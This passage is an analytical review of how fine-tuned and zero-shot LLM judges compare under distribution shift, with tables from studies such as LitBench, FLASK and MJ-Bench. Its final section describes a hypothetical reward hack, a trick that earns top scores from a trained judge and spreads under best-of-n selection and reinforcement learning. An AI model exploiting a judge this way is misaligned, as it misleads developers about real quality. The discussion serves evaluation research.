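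Altering test items without changing the correct verdict is the most useful check for an outsider, because it requires neither the training data nor new labels. But a drop in accuracy on altered items doesn't prove a leak. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy after small changes of this kind, and some fell well below chance. Its examples include the 27B Skywork judge trained on the cleaned data. Training a judge to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the accuracy loss on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, which suggests that much of the loss there came from ordinary brittleness.

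Researchers need to run the untrained backbone on both versions of the test to separate brittleness from the effect of training. Xu and Gao did this with Qwen3 8B, and the losses after fine-tuning are convincing because the loss before it was small. Wang's JudgeBench test has no such control, but prompting Llama 3.1 8B on the same 154 items, with and without the five-letter instruction, would provide one.

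## Published comparisons of trained and zero-shot judges

Many published comparisons of trained and zero-shot judges do not include the untrained backbone as a control on the same test. Which type of judge performs better varies across these studies and depends heavily on which zero-shot model the researchers chose and how far the test actually was from the training data.

### Small fine-tuned judges against GPT-4

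Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, took four fine-tuned judges that other teams had released and ran them on one another's test sets and on outside benchmarks. The judges had 7 or 13 billion parameters and came from early Llama models, so the study is now mostly of historical interest. These are the accuracies for the three judges that had learned to compare pairs:

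| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | MT-Bench | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, four adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 23% to 47% |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 55.2% | 59.0% | 17% to 43% |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 51.7% | 70.0% | 21% to 47% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.6% | 64.4% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 66.9% | 93.5% | 64% to 77% |

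GPT-4 scored highest in every column. But Auto-J, which wasn't trained on either of the first two datasets, beat GPT-3.5 on both, by 5 and 8 points. A developer who could afford only GPT-3.5 would have concluded that the trained judge transferred well.

The prompt also affected the comparison. On PandaLM's test, GPT-3.5 scored 4.6 points below PandaLM when it answered directly and 1.0 point above it when instructed to reason first. The same instruction did not improve the trained judges' results. JudgeLM and PandaLM did not follow it and kept to the output format they had learned.

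GPT-4 also supplied the labels for JudgeLM's test, which probably raised its own score there. This advantage can't explain GPT-4's lead on LLMBar's adversarial sets, where the wrong answer is more polished and all three trained judges did worse than chance.

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a narrow classifier. To support this, they trained three new judges on Prometheus's data. Two used Vicuna, a 7B chat model, and one used DeBERTa, a much older kind of language model about a twentieth the size. All three correlated with the labels at 0.81 to 0.85 and with one another at 0.95 to 0.98. Judges with unrelated errors would have correlated with one another at about 0.7, the product of their correlations with the labels. So the three judges shared most of their mistakes, despite their different architectures.

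This is good evidence that the training data determined the verdicts, but it doesn't show that training made the judges worse on unfamiliar data, because the study has no score for an untrained Vicuna or Llama. A 7B model from 2023 might have wrongly preferred the polished answers even without fine-tuning.

The trained judges' uncertainty also partly indicated which of their judgments were unreliable. Huang and colleagues measured each judge's uncertainty about its output, subtracted the backbone's own uncertainty, and sent the less confident half of the items to GPT-4. JudgeLM's average over four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. The method needs no target labels and makes half as many calls to GPT-4 as using GPT-4 for every item.

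### Format shift and domain shift

The fourth judge, Prometheus, was trained to grade one answer at a time. It scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test when Huang and colleagues showed it two answers and asked which was better, but 54.2% when they had it grade each answer separately and then compared the grades. The weights and the answers were the same, so the change in format accounts for 30 of the 60 points by which Prometheus trailed GPT-4.

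A format shift changes how the judge receives the responses or gives its verdict, while a domain shift changes what it judges, for example from chat to safety. Developers can often undo a format shift without target labels, because they know which format the judge learned and can convert the new task into it, but they have no similar remedy for a domain shift.

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) report a striking loss that probably comes mostly from the change in format between training and testing. They trained judges from Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that reads images and text, on about 33,600 labelled examples from six datasets. In every example, the judge had to give a verdict on a single image, such as whether it was safe or matched its caption. They tested the judges on MJ-Bench, where the judge picks which of two images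 is safer or better matches a caption. Training had covered both topics, but not image pairs or the MJ-Bench dataset.

The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers. Guessing gives about 50 when the answers are balanced.

| Judge, all on the same backbone | Safety, single images | Safety, pairs | Caption match, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
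| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

The supervised judge beat its untrained backbone by 17 points on single images but trailed it by 24 points on pairs of images. It had clearly learned something about unsafe images, but it couldn't apply that to pairs. The obvious next test is to show it the MJ-Bench images one at a time and pick the one it gives the higher probability of being safe. If its score recovered, as Prometheus's partly did, the 24-point gap would be weak evidence about whether its knowledge of safety transferred.

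A judge trained with reinforcement learning on the same labelled datasets beat the zero-shot judge by 9 points on safety pairs. Wu and colleagues credit the reasoning that the trained judge writes before its verdict, which they think leads it to learn the criteria instead of the format. They may be right, but reasoning at test time also gives the judge more compute to work out an unfamiliar question, and a judge fine-tuned on written reasoning might gain the same benefit without reinforcement learning. The lead of 1.2 points on caption matching is small enough to be chance.

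With the same backbone and labels, the zero-shot advantage on safety pairs was +24 or −9, depending on the training method. A paper that used only supervised fine-tuning would have reported a clear failure to transfer.

### Fine-tuning at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Model size can also reverse the result. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) studied judges that score a response from 1 to 5 against a rubric, in English, Spanish and Basque. They fine-tuned judges on 100,000 examples generated by GPT models, which they also translated into Spanish and Basque. They then tested each judge, with and without fine-tuning, on FLASK, a set of 2,000 responses that people had scored.

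The table gives the correlation between the judges' scores and the human ones. Both judges are versions of Latxa, a Llama 3.1 model adapted to Basque:

| Judge | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, zero-shot | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 70B, zero-shot | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

On FLASK, fine-tuning helped the small model and hurt the large one in all three languages. On RECON, a test set built the same way as the training data, it helped both models in every language, so failed training doesn't explain the large model's decline on FLASK.

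Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model needed the labels to judge well, while the large one could already do the task and training gave it a bias. With each pass through the training data, the 70B judge gave more responses the top score of 5. If their explanation is right, the three passes may have been too many. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on source data, which can't reveal a bias that does no harm there.

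The losses also varied by skill. The fine-tuned 70B judge got slightly better at rating conciseness and readability, but worse at rating logical correctness, factual accuracy and harmlessness. This is consistent with the judge learning the style of its training data and losing some of what it had learned before.

The size effect is less certain than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the paper's other table of FLASK results lists lower correlations for the untrained 70B model: 0.52, 0.42 and 0.37. With those figures, its lead over the fine-tuned version is 0.04 to 0.08 instead of 0.09 to 0.15. Second, the standard error of the Basque difference is about 0.03 by a rough unpaired calculation, so that lead could be due to chance.

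The choice of measure matters more. Zubiaga and colleagues also report the mean squared error, which punishes a judge for scoring everything too high or too low. By that measure, fine-tuning hurt both models in English and Spanish and helped both in Basque, and the contrast between small and large disappears:

| Mean squared error (lower is better) | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
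| 8B, zero-shot | 3.16 | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 3.84 | 4.18 | 3.04 |
| 70B, zero-shot | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.50 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 3.02 | 2.68 | 2.08 |

The correlation is a better measure of how well a judge chooses between two responses, because a bias that raises both scores equally cancels out. It is still imperfect, because a judge that gives most responses a 5 will produce many ties.

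Of these four judges, the untrained 70B model has the highest correlation in every language, so it is still the best choice for a developer who can run it. A developer limited to 8B models would do better with a fine-tuned one if they only need to rank responses.

### A trained lead in creative writing

Trained judges outperformed zero-shot judges in *LitBench*. It takes pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts, and labels the story with clearly more upvotes as the better one. The researchers trained several judges on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480. The best, a scalar judge built on an 8B Llama model, agreed with 78% of the labels. A generative judge built on a 7B Qwen model did almost as well. The best of ten zero-shot judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with 73%.

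If the two leading judges disagreed on 30% of pairs, the 95% interval for this five-point lead would be about ±2 points, so the lead is probably not due to chance. The gain is much larger on the same backbone. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58% when prompted without training, about 20 points below the trained judge.

But the test involves little distribution shift. Both sets of stories come from the same forum and went through the same filters, including one that makes the longer story win half the time. The main difference is that the training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 onwards. Unsurprisingly, the result shows that labels from a forum help a judge predict votes on that forum.

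The filters account for some of the gain. A 1B judge trained on data without the length filter levelled off at 70% on the test and usually preferred the longer story. Another, trained on pairs not matched by posting time, levelled off at 65%. Both training sets had far more pairs than the final dataset, so the source's similarity to the test mattered more than the number of pairs.

The zero-shot judges had reasonable prompts. The researchers wrote five or six (the paper gives both numbers) and chose one for each model family using 500 labelled pairs from the training data, so the zero-shot judges weren't strictly zero-shot. Like the trained judges, they used only source labels.

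However, all the prompts printed in the paper ask for an explanation before the verdict, which may lower accuracy. When the researchers trained generative judges to write out reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%. If reasoning also hurts an untrained judge on short stories, Claude might have scored higher by giving only a verdict.

LitBench, which reports the clearest win for training, has a much better test of transfer in its appendix. The researchers ran their best trained judge on five outside benchmarks, which mostly contain AI-written text and edited drafts. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest. Across all 4,736 pairs, it was right 52% of the time, so almost nothing it had learned about Reddit stories carried over. The appendix gives no zero-shot scores for these benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether prompting would have done any better, and the untrained Llama model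 may also have been close to chance.

### Trained judges compared only with each other

Two further studies measure how well trained judges perform on new data. Neither includes an untrained judge in its main results, though people could easily cite them as evidence for zero-shot judging.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, asked how long a judge stays accurate as the models it judges improve. They sorted models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained judges on pairs of responses from one group and tested them on pairs from the other, using three backbones and three training methods. In all nine combinations, a judge trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones.

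Strong responses may be harder for any judge, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Judges trained on strong responses did worse on weak ones in eight of the nine combinations, so most judges were best on the kind of response they had trained on. Retraining on strong responses improved accuracy on them every time, by up to 7.6 points for a 24B judge.

Singh and colleagues also compared judges' performance on training-set questions paired with new responses and on questions outside the training set. Nearly every judge did better on the training-set questions. This directly measures one kind of contamination, the advantage a judge gains from training on a question even when both responses are new.

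All of their measures compare a trained judge with another trained judge, or with itself on different data, so they can't show whether the backbone would have done better without training.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "zero-shot" confusingly, to mean that a judge has no training data from the target, which is true of every source-trained judge. The paper studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small judge learns from human labels and then labels the data for a larger one. Le, Cao and colleagues trained 8B scalar judges this way on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, such as two other collections of helpful and unhelpful replies.

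Le and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar datasets, ordinary weak-to-strong judges scored 6.37 points below a ceiling, apparently the same model trained on the target dataset's own labels. The researchers attribute 1.15 points of that gap to mistakes in the small judge's labels. A judge trained on real labels from a different dataset would still lose the remaining 5.2 points. To beat that judge, an untrained model would have to come within about 5 points of one trained on the target dataset.

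They also found that the training method makes a large difference. Their own method penalises large drift in the judge's internal activations from the original model's. For a Llama judge trained on a dataset called HelpSteer3, this raised accuracy by 6.7 points on one unfamiliar dataset and 3.1 on another, with the same backbone and labels. Stopping training early, using only source data to decide when, raised it by about 2.3 and 1.5 points. However, a Qwen judge trained on the same dataset lost 2.6 points on one target. Still, a zero-shot lead of five or six points over a judge with default training could be due to the training method.

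An untrained baseline can also go into the metric itself. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, which tests whether models trained on easy questions can answer hard ones. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data can deliver:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy-trained} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard-trained} - \text{untrained}}$$

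If a model's accuracy on hard questions is 60% untrained, 70% after training on easy data and 72% after training on hard data, easy data recovers 10 of the 12 points gained from hard data, or 83%. In the study, easy data often did nearly as well as hard data. The study tested question answering, so it is only indirect evidence about judges.

This ratio depends heavily on the untrained score. If a better prompt raised that score from 60% to 69%, the share recovered would fall from 83% to 33% with no change in either trained model. A poor zero-shot prompt therefore makes transfer look better than it is. GENIES also subtracts a zero-shot score, but it divides by an accuracy instead of a difference, which keeps its results more stable.

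Ratios of this kind can be meaningless when the denominator is small. Le and colleagues report a similar ratio of 1,537.5% for one judge. The denominator, inferred from the surrounding figures, was about 0.08 points, so the judge improved by little more than one point.

### An audit of the six studies

The table puts the six studies with judges side by side. Positive gaps favour the zero-shot judge.

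| Study | Same backbone? | Several prompts? | How the trained judge was chosen | Compute | Contamination check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | No | On two test sets | Released judges, used as they were | Unmatched, 7B and 13B against GPT-4 | None, and GPT-4 labelled some tests | +12 to +18 points on MT-Bench |
| Zubiaga and colleagues | Yes | Full and partial translations | Source validation loss | Same model size | None | Correlation +0.09 to +0.15 at 70B, −0.07 to −0.10 at 8B |
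| Wu and colleagues | Yes | No | Both training methods reported | Same model, but one judge learned to reason first | Target dataset kept out of training | Safety pairs, +24 (supervised) and −9 (reinforcement) |
| *LitBench* | Yes, for the smaller models | Five or six, chosen on source labels | Best test score among several judges | Trained judges much smaller than Claude | Test stories newer than training stories | −5 against the best model, −20 on the same backbone |
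| Singh and colleagues | Trained judges only | No | All nine combinations reported | Matched within each backbone | Seen and unseen questions separated | Not measured |
| Le and colleagues | Trained judges only | Scalar judges need none | Source data only | Matched within each model family | None | Not measured |

Only Zubiaga et al. and Wu et al. test the same backbone with and without training on data that differs substantially from the source. Each found a case where training helped and a case where it hurt. Neither reports how much the zero-shot judge's results vary with prompt wording, so a few points of any gap could come from the wording.

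LitBench's 78% and 73% are each the highest of several scores on the test set. Picking the highest inflates both a little, but with 2,480 pairs the effect should be small compared with the five-point lead, and it is too small to matter for the 20-point gain on the same backbone.

### Accuracy and usefulness as a reward

All of these studies rank judges by how well they agree with labels on a fixed set of responses. Judging is harder when the judge supplies rewards, because optimisation favours whatever responses the judge scores highest, and those may be very unlike the test pairs.

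Suppose 1% of a model's responses are bad but contain a trick that always earns the top score from a trained judge. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, and the judge gets those pairs wrong. If it is right on 80% of the other pairs, the trick lowers its accuracy only from 80% to about 78%. A zero-shot judge that doesn't reward the trick but has an accuracy of 75% would look worse on the test.

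If the trained judge picks the best of $n$ responses, it chooses a bad one whenever the trick appears at all:

$$P(\text{bad pick}) = 1 - 0.99^n$$

This is 15% with 16 responses and 47% with 64. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because rewarding the trick makes it more common in later responses. The judge with the higher test accuracy would then be a much worse reward.

LitBench's judge has 70% accuracy but is biased toward length. A writing model trained on its scores would probably learn to write longer stories, whether or not they were better.

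LitBench also tested how well its best judge picks out good responses. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained judge chose the best and the worst of each 64. People who compared the two preferred the judge's favourite 56.4% of the time, although the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart.

This isn't directly comparable to the judge's 78% on Reddit stories, because individual readers disagree more than vote totals do, and stories by one or two strong models may all be of similar quality. With 10 to 13 readers for each pair, the standard error would be a little over two points if every vote were independent, but it is larger because votes on the same pair are correlated. The judge probably does better than chance at this task, but not by much. Nobody gave Claude the same 64 stories to rank, so the experiment doesn't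 show which judge would make the better reward.

Le and colleagues ran a smaller check of this kind, in which judges picked the best of four responses. Their method improved the picks on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets, in line with its better accuracy. Picking from four responses is a weak test of a judge, though, because a trick that appears in 1% of responses would appear in only about 4% of such sets. Le and colleagues leave full reinforcement learning to future work.

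Reward models with similar accuracy can also make different choices, as Eisenstein and colleagues showed. To test whether a trained or a zero-shot judge makes the better reward, a study could give both the same large set of candidates for each prompt and check their top picks against an answer key. Raising the number of candidates from 4 to 64 would show whether either judge's picks get worse as selection pressure increases.
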